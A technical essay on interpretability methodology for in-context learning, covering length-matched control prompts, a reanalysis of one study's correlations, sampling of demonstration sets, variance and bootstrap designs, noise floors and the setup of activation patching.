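Here $h_{FS}$ is the state with demonstrations and $h_{\text{rand}}$ the state with random text. Two models illustrate the intended use.

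| Model | Shift with demonstrations | Shift with random text | Content delta | Change in news accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | −2.5 points |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | +23.5 points |

In Llama, random text produced a shift 79 per cent as large as that of the demonstrations, compared with 14 per cent in Granite. Ovcharov concluded that length caused most of Llama's shift, while the content of the demonstrations caused most of Granite's. Across the ten models, content delta had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the gain in news accuracy (p = 0.043), compared with a correlation of 0.20 for the raw shift. He argues that content-driven change helps a model, and that researchers who don't control for length risk concluding the opposite.

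He also set the final token's attention to the demonstrations to zero in every layer and head of Llama, the only model that demonstrations made worse on both tasks. Its accuracy on the news task rose from 55.9 to 59.3 per cent, slightly above the 58.3 per cent it reached without demonstrations. He took this as causal confirmation that the content of the demonstrations harmed the model while the longer context helped it.

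### Rechecking the results

The study's abstract reports that length accounts for 40 to 79 per cent of the observed shift. However, dividing the random-text shift by the few-shot shift in the results table gives a range of 11 to 79 per cent, with a median of about 22. Only three of the twelve models (Llama, DeepSeek R1 14B and Mistral 7B) reach 40 per cent. According to the text, Gemma 3 12B has the smallest content-driven share, at 14 per cent, but its share in the table is 88 per cent, one of the highest.

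The contrast between correlations of 0.20 and 0.65 is also misleading, because the 0.20 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how well the points fit a straight line, while the 0.65 is a rank correlation, which uses only their order. The following results for news give both statistics for both measures, calculated from the published values.

| Statistic | Raw shift | Content delta |
|---|---|---|
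| Pearson correlation, ten models | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Rank correlation, ten models | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Rank correlation without Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Rank correlation without Granite 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.86 |

The rank correlation for content delta matches the reported 0.65 apart from rounding, but the Pearson correlation for raw shift is 0.37, not 0.20. All the correlations are positive, so the random-text control does not reverse the sign of the relationship, as the study claims. Even the correlation for raw shift is evidence against the idea that a larger shift means more harm.

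The third row shows why the rank correlation rises. Subtracting the random-text shift changes Llama's place in the ranking but keeps the other nine models in the same order. Content delta's apparent advantage in the ranking therefore depends on Llama, the only model that Ovcharov ran in a compressed 4-bit version. He names Granite as the most influential model and reports that the correlation falls to 0.50 without it. Calculated from the published values, however, the correlation rises to 0.86 without Granite and falls to about 0.5 without Llama. With only ten models, sampling error would make any of these correlations uncertain.

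The intervention on Llama is also weak evidence. The accuracies correspond to 114 correct answers out of 204 with demonstrations, 119 without them, and 121 with attention to them blocked. Blocking attention gained seven texts, and the claim that the longer context helped is based on the two-text difference between blocking attention and having no demonstrations. By the study's own significance test, even the original loss of five texts from adding demonstrations could be due to chance.

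Some of the demonstrations' content could still reach the answer despite the blocking. Only the final token was blocked from attending to the demonstrations. The query tokens could still attend to them, and the final token could attend to the query.

Attention knockout, which applies to every position, would block this route and also help explain the effect of length. The query would keep its late position but could not attend to the extra text, so its shift from the zero-shot state would measure the effect of position alone. Comparing this run with the random-text run would show what the extra tokens add. Ovcharov attributes the length effect to positional encoding and the processing of a longer context, but his experiments do not separate the two.

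The study still gives good reason to use a length control. Random text shifted the hidden states of all twelve models, and in Llama it produced most of the shift that researchers would have attributed to the demonstrations without the control.

### Why subtracting distances does not isolate content

Content delta is the difference between two representation shifts, and it does not measure direction because representation shift does not. Testing more models would not solve this more basic problem.

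Suppose the few-shot state lies 60 degrees to one side of the zero-shot state and the random-text state lies 60 degrees to the other. The few-shot and random-text states are then 120 degrees apart, a cosine distance of 1.5. But the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so both shifts from the zero-shot state are 0.5, content delta is 0, and the demonstrations' content seems to have no effect.

In general, if the two states lie at angles $\theta_F$ and $\theta_R$ from the zero-shot state, and these add up to at most 180 degrees, the angle $\varphi$ between them can be anything in the range

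$$|\theta_F - \theta_R| \;\le\; \varphi \;\le\; \theta_F + \theta_R.$$

Llama's average shifts correspond to angles of about 47 and 42 degrees. If these came from a single prompt, the distance between its few-shot and random-text states could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.98. For Granite, with angles of about 67 and 24 degrees, the range is 0.27 to 1.02. Because these ranges overlap, the content of the demonstrations may have changed Llama's state more than Granite's, even though Llama's content delta is only 0.067 and Granite's is 0.523.

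This may also resolve a tension in the study. Ovcharov says that Llama hardly processes the content of the demonstrations, but also that this content harms the model's performance. The content delta can be small even when content has a large effect, so a small delta is no reason to think that Llama ignores the demonstrations.

A study that uses this control should also report the direct distance between the two long prompts,

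$$d = 1 - \cos(h_{FS}, h_{\text{rand}}).$$

Computing $d$, the distance between the two hidden states, requires no further runs of the model, since both states are already available. It needs to be compared with a noise floor, which is the distance between the states that two different random texts produce. If $d$ is well above that floor, something about the demonstrations other than their length affects the hidden state.

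We cannot tell from the direct distance which property of the demonstrations is responsible, because demonstrations differ from random tokens in language, grammar, topic, format and label words as well as in their input-label mapping. Ovcharov acknowledges that random text differs in more than length and suggests shuffled demonstrations and wrong labels as finer controls.

### Other ways to match length

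Random tokens are only one possible replacement. The table applies the main options to the sentiment prompt.

| Control | In the sentiment prompt | What it keeps besides length and query position | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Unconnected words before the query | Little else | Unlike ordinary text |
| Neutral filler | "Note:" repeated many times | Little else | Repetition may have its own effect |
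| Unrelated fluent text | Instructions for tidying an office | Grammar and coherence | Adds a new topic, usually without labels |
| Scrambled demonstrations | The same tokens in another order | Every token | May suggest a misleading pattern |
| Demonstrations of another task | Countries and their capitals | The layout of inputs and answers | May lead the model to perform the other task |
| Matched pairs | Two prompts chosen or built to have equal token counts | Depends on the pair | Few pairs may qualify |

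**Neutral filler** is the easiest to make, but it can undercorrect for the effect of extra text. Repeated tokens tend to have similar hidden states, so they probably raise a measure such as residual rank less than varied text of the same length would. Nyoma found that lies still scored higher than padded honest answers on all 20 facts, so the number of tokens alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the variety of the extra text in the lie prompts might contribute. Induction heads also respond to repetition, so filler is a poor choice for studying them.

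**Unrelated fluent text** is closer to ordinary prompts. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested written instructions for data-science tasks. Its control was a set of equally long instructions for arranging a shared office-supply station, with the same kind of headings, steps and examples. The control therefore looked like a useful document but lacked the relevant advice. The researcher could use office instructions for the sentiment prompt too, although doing so would also remove the alternation of reviews and labels.

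Mai and colleagues used a closer replacement, a placeholder about as long as the original reminder that contained only an instruction to read the material and answer in the right format. Like the reminder, it changed features related to instructions and text structure, which suggests that part of the original shift came from adding any instruction at all. Only the real reminder substantially raised the features for analytical reasoning, so length alone cannot explain that increase. But the placeholder contains much less analytical language than the reminder, so the problem with counting the reminder's own tokens remains.

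**Scrambling** keeps the original tokens, so it controls for vocabulary as well as length. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested it on a copying task with five Pythia models, a family of small open models from 2023. The query listed four tokens and repeated the first two, and the correct answer was the third. They gave each model the query alone, after two demonstrations of copying, or after the same demonstrations with their 16 tokens scrambled and the separators left in place. The table shows accuracy averaged over six groups of tokens, with 675 prompts per group in each condition.

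| Model | Query alone | With demonstrations | With scrambled demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

In the smallest model, scrambled tokens helped as much as real demonstrations, so the gain did not depend on the copying pattern. In the three largest, scrambled tokens lowered accuracy considerably. In Pythia-1b, demonstrations therefore raised accuracy by 6 points compared with the query alone, but by 45 points compared with the scrambled prompt. Most of the 45-point difference comes from the scrambled prompt's low accuracy.

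Makou and colleagues point out that this design cannot separate the benefit of coherent demonstrations from the harm of scrambling. Scrambling may do harm because the text still contains every token twice, but often with a different token after it the second time. This may be evidence that repeated tokens do not predict what follows, which is the opposite of what the query requires. A study that uses scrambling should also report the zero-shot result to show whether the demonstrations helped or the control did harm.

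The copying experiment measured only answers. In another test, the same researchers traced Pythia-160m's circuits for the 21-token copying prompt and for an 11-token version without the unrelated tokens in the middle. The two circuits overlapped by only 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet each largely worked on the other's prompts. This fits the paper's main result that different-looking circuits can do the same job. Circuits from equally long prompts with rarer or more common tokens overlapped about as much (0.56). The low overlap is therefore not evidence that the model copies differently in short prompts.

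Demonstrations of another task keep inputs and answers in the usual places in a few-shot prompt, but in natural tasks they also change the vocabulary and the label space. A model given countries and their capitals may answer a film review with a city, so its hidden state will reflect the substitute task as well as the absence of the original one.

Artificial tasks can avoid most of this because they allow exact swaps that film reviews rarely permit. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used three-word patterns such as "cat dog cat", in which the third word repeats the first. Swapping the first two words gives "dog cat cat", in which the third repeats the second. The study made this swap in every demonstration and in the query, so the two prompts contained the same words and had the same correct answer but followed different rules. Before using a prompt, the study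 also checked that every demonstration was exactly six tokens long.

Matched pairs control for the most when the researcher can write both prompts. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) used pairs of 45-token prompts that were identical except for two labels. In one version, labels such as "foo" and "bar" each occurred twice, and in the other, every label occurred once. Length, query position and input texts therefore cannot explain a difference in results between the versions. However, the comparison tests only what changes when labels recur.

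Finding matched pairs in existing data is harder. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) investigated whether hidden states distinguish mathematical problems from factual questions. In the original data, token count alone separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.994, meaning that a randomly chosen problem was longer than a randomly chosen question about 99 per cent of the time. Pairing items of nearly equal length left only 20 examples, too few to test a probe with 1,024 dimensions.

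Nabi then drew on four datasets instead of two and matched the groups within length bins ten tokens wide. This produced 400 examples, though part of the increase came from the larger pool. The AUROC for length fell to 0.66, which is much better but still above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so length still carried some information. A classifier that used only the words scored 0.991 on the matched set, so matching length had barely changed the difference in vocabulary.

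For any control, researchers should count tokens with the tokenizer of the model they are studying. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, padded prompts with spaces until they had the same number of characters, but their token counts still differed by a median of 4.1 per cent, or about 20 tokens in a 500-token prompt. Which of two texts is longer can also depend on the tokenizer. One of the office-supply controls in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* was 0.55 per cent shorter than the original under one tokenizer and 0.84 per cent longer under another. A gap that small hardly matters for an average over a long prompt, but even one extra token moves the final colon, so a script that reads a fixed position would record the wrong hidden state.

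## Drawing demonstration sets and estimating noise

After choosing a control prompt, the researcher must decide which reviews to include in the prompts, how many prompts to run and how to calculate the error bar. These decisions determine whether a result applies to film reviews in general or only to the four reviews in one prompt. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) raises the same problem for models, since researchers study only a few and struggle to specify which population they represent. Trott adds in a footnote that the use of particular prompts complicates the question further.

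### A sampling procedure

For the sentiment task, the procedure has seven steps.

1. Define the pool, meaning the labelled reviews from which demonstrations may come.
2. Fix the number of demonstrations, here at four.
3. Balance the labels, here with two positive and two negative reviews in every set.
4. Randomize the order separately for each set.
5. Keep the queries, and near-copies of them, out of the pool.
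6. Log which reviews each prompt contains and how many different reviews the whole study uses.
7. Use the same sets and queries in every condition.

Demonstration sets drawn from a small pool overlap. Two sets of $k$ reviews from a pool of $N$ share $k^2/N$ reviews on average. With four demonstrations, that is one shared review for a pool of 16 but 0.04 for a pool of 400. Twenty overlapping sets contain less information about film reviews in general than twenty independent ones. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same problem in test questions, where near-duplicates add little information but make the sample look larger. The log in step 6 can be used to check for overlap and for demonstrations with too little variety, which can produce a task vector for the wrong task.

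Without step 5, the query could also appear among the demonstrations. An induction head could then find the earlier copy and promote its label, allowing the model to answer without classifying the query's sentiment.

Step 7 allows the researcher to analyse differences within pairs. If a measurement has standard deviation $\sigma$ in both conditions and correlation $r$ between them, the difference has variance

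$$\text{Var}(y_A - y_B) = 2\sigma^2(1 - r).$$

With unrelated prompts, $r$ is 0 and the variance is $2\sigma^2$. When $r$ is 0.8, the variance falls to $0.4\sigma^2$, so pairing gives the same precision as five times as many unpaired prompts. A shuffled-label prompt should therefore contain the same reviews in the same order as its true-label partner. The same principle applies when comparing models. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) scored every model on the same set of samples for each random seed.

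### Order and the last label

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that reordering the same demonstrations could take a model from near state-of-the-art accuracy to random guessing. An order that worked well for one model did not necessarily work well for another. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) traced part of this sensitivity in GPT-3 to the model's tendency to predict labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end.

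Newer models still depend on order, though usually less than older ones. Li and colleagues found that the standard deviation of accuracy across orders ranged from 0.0115 in Gemma-2 9B to 0.0362 in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. GPT-5 nano's accuracy varied more with order (0.0234) than with the choice of demonstrations (0.0198). To give different demonstrations "the same order", the researchers sorted each set by label and then alphabetically, and applied one fixed permutation to all the sets. In classification tasks, this gives every set the same sequence of labels.

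When a study draws new demonstrations in a new random order for each prompt, its results vary with both selection and order. Li and colleagues' average figures for the two imply a combined standard deviation between about 0.023 and 0.030. The exact value depends on how much of the variation comes from particular combinations of demonstrations and order, because both averages include that variation.

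Adding demonstrations can make accuracy more sensitive to their order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders of the same demonstrations and found that accuracy varied little on classification tasks. On reasoning tasks, where the demonstrations included worked reasoning, the variation increased with the number of demonstrations.

The last label can also affect internal measurements even when the answers show no obvious bias. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found about two dozen attention heads in Qwen3-4B-Base that lower the score of the most recent label. Removing them nearly tripled the model's margin in favour of the correct answer, but left the model biased towards the last label. If every prompt ended on a negative review, these heads would lower the score of "negative" every time, and a researcher might conclude that they respond to that word.

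Random ordering balances the last label only on average. With 20 sets, there is about a 12 per cent chance that at least 14 will end on the same label. It is safer to make exactly ten sets end on each label, randomize the rest of the order, and report results for the two groups separately as well as together.

Demonstration sets can affect a model's predictions differently even when their labels are balanced and in the same order. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, gave the 2021 model GPT-J four such sets of news articles, each dominated by a different topic. Over 100 test articles, 25 from each category, the average probability of "business" ranged from 0.25 to 0.34 and was highest with the business-themed set. The researchers chose these sets to differ, so random sets would probably vary less, but the result is still a good reason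 to use many random sets.

Some researchers search for the best order of demonstrations. In classification tasks, Li and colleagues needed to try only 16 to 32 orders on separate development data to reach over 98 per cent of the best order's accuracy. This is sensible when the aim is accuracy, but measurements of the model's internals under the best order may not apply to ordinary prompts, because that order was chosen for its high accuracy.

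### The variance of an average

Suppose $y_{ij}$ is the difference between two conditions, such as a change in logit difference, for demonstration set $i$ and query $j$. It has four parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect, $a_i$ is the amount by which set $i$ raises or lowers the result on all queries, and $b_j$ is the corresponding amount for query $j$. The term $c_{ij}$ is the deviation specific to the combination of set $i$ and query $j$, which can arise, for instance, when one demonstration closely resembles the query. The three deviations have mean zero and variances $\sigma_D^2$, $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_{DQ}^2$, respectively.

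In a crossed design, every one of $n_D$ sets appears with every one of $n_Q$ queries. The overall average then contains the mean of $n_D$ set effects, $n_Q$ query effects and $n_D n_Q$ combination effects. The variance of a mean of $n$ independent values is their variance divided by $n$, and variances of independent terms add up, so

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{n_D} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n_Q} + \frac{\sigma_{DQ}^2}{n_D n_Q}.$$

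A noise estimate covers only the choices that vary in the study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging reduces variation from items and prompt variants, but not the influence of a fixed choice such as the model. A single prompt template used throughout is also a fixed choice, so drawing more demonstration sets doesn't remove its influence.

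To illustrate how much the design matters, suppose the standard deviations are 0.10 for demonstration sets, 0.20 for queries and 0.20 for combinations of the two, and the researcher can run 200 comparisons.

| Design | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 set, 200 queries | 0.01/1 + 0.04/200 + 0.04/200 | 0.102 |
| 20 sets crossed with 10 queries | 0.01/20 + 0.04/10 + 0.04/200 | 0.069 |
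| 8 sets crossed with 25 queries | 0.01/8 + 0.04/25 + 0.04/200 | 0.055 |
| 20 sets, each with its own 10 queries | 0.01/20 + 0.04/200 + 0.04/200 | 0.030 |
| 200 fresh pairs of one set and one query | 0.01/200 + 0.04/200 + 0.04/200 | 0.021 |

With one demonstration set, almost all the uncertainty comes from the choice of set, and even a million queries would leave a standard error of 0.10. But a researcher who treats the 200 queries as independent will calculate $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.04}/\sqrt{200} = 0.02$, which is about five times too small. The set's effect is the same for every query, so it does not add to the spread between queries.

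In the design with 20 sets and 10 queries, most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of queries. For a given number of comparisons, a crossed design is most precise when $n_Q/n_D = \sigma_Q^2/\sigma_D^2$. The variance ratio here is 4, so 8 sets with 25 queries give a more precise estimate. If the claim is only about those 10 queries, the query-variance term drops out and the standard error for the original design falls to 0.026.

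Drawing a new demonstration set and a new query for every comparison gives the most precise average. The results will have a standard deviation of about 0.30, but the researcher cannot tell how much of it comes from the sets, the queries or their combinations. Giving each set its own ten queries is a good compromise because it separates the variation between sets from the rest.

Crossed designs also save computing time, because researchers can store the hidden states over the demonstrations and reuse them for every query. They can run a small crossed pilot to estimate the three variances, then use those estimates to choose the main design.

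For the pilot, the researcher can calculate three mean squares. $MS_D$ is $n_Q$ times the variance of the set averages, $MS_Q$ is $n_D$ times the variance of the query averages, and $MS_{DQ}$ is the variance that remains after subtracting both kinds of average, with $(n_D-1)(n_Q-1)$ as its divisor. The estimates are

$$\hat\sigma_D^2 = \frac{MS_D - MS_{DQ}}{n_Q}, \qquad \hat\sigma_Q^2 = \frac{MS_Q - MS_{DQ}}{n_D}, \qquad \hat\sigma_{DQ}^2 = MS_{DQ}.$$

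With 20 sets and 10 queries, the invented example would on average give mean squares of 0.14 for sets, 0.84 for queries and 0.04 for the residual, so the set variance is (0.14 − 0.04)/10 = 0.01. When the true variance is small, an estimate can be negative by chance, and researchers usually report negative estimates as zero.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used this method to separate differences between texts from differences between the models that scored them. With one measurement per combination, the last component also includes any random variation between runs, as *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) notes for its own design. This matters little for most internal measurements, which barely change between runs.

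### What counts as one observation

A prompt of 100 tokens gives 100 hidden states at each layer, but these are not 100 independent observations. They come from the same demonstrations in the same order, and attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If any two of $m$ measurements from the same prompt have correlation $\rho$, their average is only as precise as that of

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

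independent measurements. With 100 tokens and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Longer prompts barely help, since the number can never exceed $1/\rho$.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating such measurements as independent. It suggests averaging within each cluster of related measurements, using a statistical model that represents the clusters, or resampling whole clusters. The same applies to several outputs from one prompt. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one analysis had 195 rows but only 75 distinct prompts, and the study used the prompts as its units. Counting rows would have made the result look more certain than it was.

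Repeated runs of the same prompt are also a poor substitute for more prompts. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated scores on the same programming task. Compared with running each task once, even endless repetition would reduce the variance of an average score by only 41 per cent at the lowest correlation and 5 per cent at the highest.

Rewording a prompt can change results more than rerunning it. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested how accurately three models called software tools in response to 150 requests. They ran each request ten times and also tried four trivial changes in wording, such as removing extra spaces or putting neutral labels around the request. They reported that the variation from rewording was 11 to 58 times as large as that from reruns, though the actual difference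 may be smaller.

In these ratios, the standard deviation for rewording describes the change on a single request, while the one for reruns describes the change in an average over 150 requests. Averaging 150 independent values is enough to make a standard deviation about 12 times smaller. The study's appendix also gives rerun figures for single requests, which can be compared directly with the rewording figure.

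| Model | Reported ratio | Rerun SD per request | Rewording SD per request | Like-for-like ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | about 4 points | 16 points | about 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | about 10 points | 10 points | about 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 11 points | 19 points | about 1.7 |

Rewording prompts therefore mattered much more than reruns for the smallest model, somewhat more for Gemini, and no more for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Chen and colleagues measured only the models' answers, and they ran the models on providers' servers, where reruns may vary more than on a researcher's own machine. Their advice to spend computing time on more prompts rather than reruns still makes sense for internal measurements, because rerunning the same prompt doesn't show how a result varies between demonstration sets.

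### Bootstrapping over sets

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data and recalculating the result each time. The researcher has to resample the units that were independent in the original data. For 20 sets crossed with 10 queries, the steps are as follows.

1. Draw 20 sets with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw ten queries in the same way.
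3. Average the results for all combinations of the drawn sets and queries, keeping the two conditions and all tokens of each prompt together.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

When resampling to estimate noise, it is essential to keep related measurements together. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), for example, had 100 generated texts for each of 100 prompts. It resampled the prompts with replacement 2,000 times, keeping all the texts for each prompt drawn. If a study also uses its data to select heads or fit a probe, it should repeat that step on every resample, because other prompts might have led to different heads or a different probe.

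Drawing sets and queries separately makes the interval slightly too wide, because the procedure counts the variation from combinations of set and query about three times. In the invented example, the standard error would be about 0.071 instead of 0.069, which hardly matters. If each set has its own queries, the researcher can draw sets and keep each set's queries with it.

The bootstrap works poorly with very few sets. With four sets, it underestimates the standard error by about 13 per cent on average, and with three, only ten different combinations are possible. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) had this problem with sentence templates. It resampled templates and then items within them, but it had only three or four groups of templates, so it also reported intervals from resampling items alone. Those intervals leave out the variation between templates, so neither kind is fully satisfactory.

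For a simple average over four demonstration sets, a 95% interval based on the t-distribution is better than one based on the normal distribution. It extends 3.18 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, because four sets give only a rough estimate of the spread between sets. That spread cannot be estimated from a single set.

### Variation in patching effects and circuits

Méloux and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of this kind of variation in activation patching. Their tasks did not use few-shot prompts, but generalizing from a sample of prompts poses the same problem. In gpt2-small, they calculated the exact patching effect of every connection on each pair of inputs. This gave the standard deviation across pairs mentioned earlier, which was about half the mean. With that much variation, it takes 25 independent pairs to reduce the standard error to 10 per cent of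 the mean effect.

Exact patching is slow because it needs a separate run for every connection, so many studies use an approximation. Edge attribution patching, for instance, multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output score changes with that activation:

$$S(e) \approx \nabla_{M_e} Y \cdot \big(M_e(x_{\text{corr}}) - M_e(x)\big).$$

Assuming that the output changes linearly makes it possible to estimate the effects of all connections at once. But the standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean, so a precision of 10 per cent would take more than 100 pairs. The additional variation comes from the linear approximation and is not evidence about the model.

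Méloux and colleagues then examined how this affects whole circuits in gpt2-small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the inputs, repeated the full circuit search on each, and compared the results with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561 for the bootstrap samples, 0.790 for newly generated inputs and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72 per cent of their connections.

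The averages for bootstrapping and paraphrasing are not directly comparable, because only the bootstrapping average includes subject-verb agreement, where circuits were unusually stable. On the five combinations of model and task with published results for both, the overlap was 0.43 under bootstrapping and 0.80 under paraphrasing.

The bootstrap circuits were also much worse than the paraphrase circuits at reproducing the model's behaviour. In a task where the model had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of inputs under bootstrap but only 16 per cent under paraphrase. Redrawing from the same inputs seems unlikely to cause such a large difference by itself, so the two experiments may have differed in some other way. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding from them that the choice of inputs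 matters much more than their wording.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap samples, before a study describes a circuit as stable. Two circuits of equal size must share about 89 per cent of their connections to reach 0.8. Only one of the eight published bootstrap averages is that high, the one for subject-verb agreement in gpt2-small. But the measure gives every connection equal weight, so a circuit that falls short may still have a stable core of important connections. Méloux and colleagues also found overlaps as low as 0.07 when they changed the method of analysis, and the choice of corrupted prompt can alter the circuit too.

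Chance also affects which components are selected as the strongest. Even if none of the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-4B-Base had any effect, the largest measured effect would typically be more than three standard errors above zero. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* therefore selects heads on one draw of prompts, tests them on a fresh draw, and bases its main figures on the second draw, where effects due only to chance should disappear.

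### Measuring the noise floor

A researcher can measure the noise floor of a representation shift by splitting the pool of reviews into two disjoint halves, drawing demonstration sets from each, and comparing the hidden states they produce for the same queries. The sets should match in label balance, length and template, so that they differ only in which reviews they contain.

The noise floor must involve the same amount of averaging as the result. If a study reports the average shift between individual prompts, the floor is the average shift between individual prompts from the two halves. If the study first averages hidden states over 20 sets, the floor must also compare averages over 20 sets, which will lie much closer together than individual prompts do. Comparing an averaged result with a single-prompt floor could hide a real effect, and comparing a single-prompt result with an averaged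 floor could make noise look like an effect.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, worked out the floor for a common type of direction, the difference between the average hidden states of two classes of prompts. If $n$ is the number of prompts per class, $d$ the number of dimensions, and $\rho$ the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation within a class along one dimension, then directions from two halves of the data have an expected cosine similarity of about

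$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, $\kappa$ was between 180 and 627 depending on the layer. Directions computed from two halves of the prompts therefore had a cosine of 0.978 to 0.994, although both estimated the same direction. The noise floor, measured as one minus the cosine, was 0.006 to 0.022.

The split-half floor is somewhat too high for a result from the full data because each half contains only half the prompts. For two independent samples of full size, the same derivation gives $1/(1 + 2/\kappa)$, or about half the distance. The split-half floor is therefore cautious, and small effects may fall below it.

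Varshney used a noise floor to test whether storing the model's weights at lower precision changes the direction. With 89 prompts per class, the distance between the original direction and the 4-bit version was 0.035. Splitting the prompts at random 200 times within the 4-bit model gave an average distance of 0.020, which served as the floor, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The rule was to report a change if the distance was more than two standard deviations above the floor, which was 0.030 here. The 4-bit direction therefore counted as changed.

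The 8-bit version was only 0.0001 away from the original. Varshney reports this as no detected movement and does not claim that the direction stayed the same. A result below the floor means the method could not distinguish the change from noise, and with few prompts even a large change can fall below the floor. The study covers one small model and simulated compression, but the procedure applies more widely.

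Researchers should estimate the noise floor separately for each condition, because one may be noisier than the other. For instance, prompts with random labels may produce more varied hidden states than prompts with true labels. A floor estimated only from the true-label prompts would then be too low, and ordinary noise in the random-label condition could look like an effect.

A related method helps when a study ranks attention heads. The researcher measures every head's effect on both halves of the data and calculates the correlation across heads. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) treats effects as reliable if this correlation is at least 0.6 and as unresolvable if it is below 0.3. It also estimates the highest correlation that the effects could show with some other property of the heads:

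$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{\text{effect}} \cdot r_{\text{property}}}.$$

If the two split-half correlations are 0.25 and 0.81, the observed correlation between the effect and the property has a ceiling of about 0.45, even if the two are perfectly related, so a low correlation in such data is not evidence that they are unrelated. These figures describe half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, estimates the reliability of the full data. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), for example, the formula raised the lowest split-half correlation on one benchmark from 0.60 to 0.75.

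The method also works for circuits, provided that the tasks have the same number of prompts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the 100 strongest connections in each half of its data, over ten random splits. Its tasks had between 145 and 500 prompt pairs, and according to the paper, a task with more pairs may show a higher overlap for that reason alone.

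### Stable results that are wrong

Two halves of the data can agree closely on a wrong conclusion. For instance, if every prompt ends on a negative review, the last label affects both halves in the same way. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) notes about its own measurements that a stable output may still be incorrect.

A mathematical guarantee of stability does not remove this problem. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a circuit search on many random subsets of the data. They keep the components that nearly every search selects, exclude those that nearly every search rejects, and make no decision about the rest. If each example has a 90 per cent chance of being left out of a subset and the threshold for agreement is 95 per cent, the decisions to keep or exclude components will, with high statistical confidence, stay the same after any five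 additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset. But if the last label in every prompt is "negative", five replacements will hardly weaken that pattern, and the guarantee may well cover components that only track the last label.

A deliberate split can detect a suspected confound that random splits miss. The researcher groups the demonstration sets by whether their last label is "positive" or "negative", then compares the distance between the two groups with the noise floor from random splits of the same size. If the distance is clearly larger, the last label affects the measurement. The same test works for review length, template, or any other property that varies within the study.

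## Choosing paired prompts for activation patching

A patching result will be misleading if the two prompts in each pair differ in the wrong way, even if the sample of prompts is well drawn. The difference between the prompts determines which parts of the model the experiment can detect, and the size of that difference determines how precisely the experiment can measure them.

### Three runs, in either direction

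Suppose the clean prompt is the sentiment prompt with its true labels, and the corrupted prompt swaps "positive" and "negative" in every demonstration. Both prompts use the same query, "I would gladly see it again". To restore a clean activation, the researcher copies it from the clean run into the corrupted run.

1. Run the clean prompt, store its activations and record the logit difference between "positive" and "negative".
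2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the same logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as an attention head's output at the last colon, with its stored clean value.

If the three logit differences are 4.0, 0.0 and 3.0, the replacement restored three quarters of the gap. Many studies report this share:

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

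*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), for instance, uses a formula of this form to trace how models count the letters in a word, and scores all three runs against the clean prompt's correct answer.

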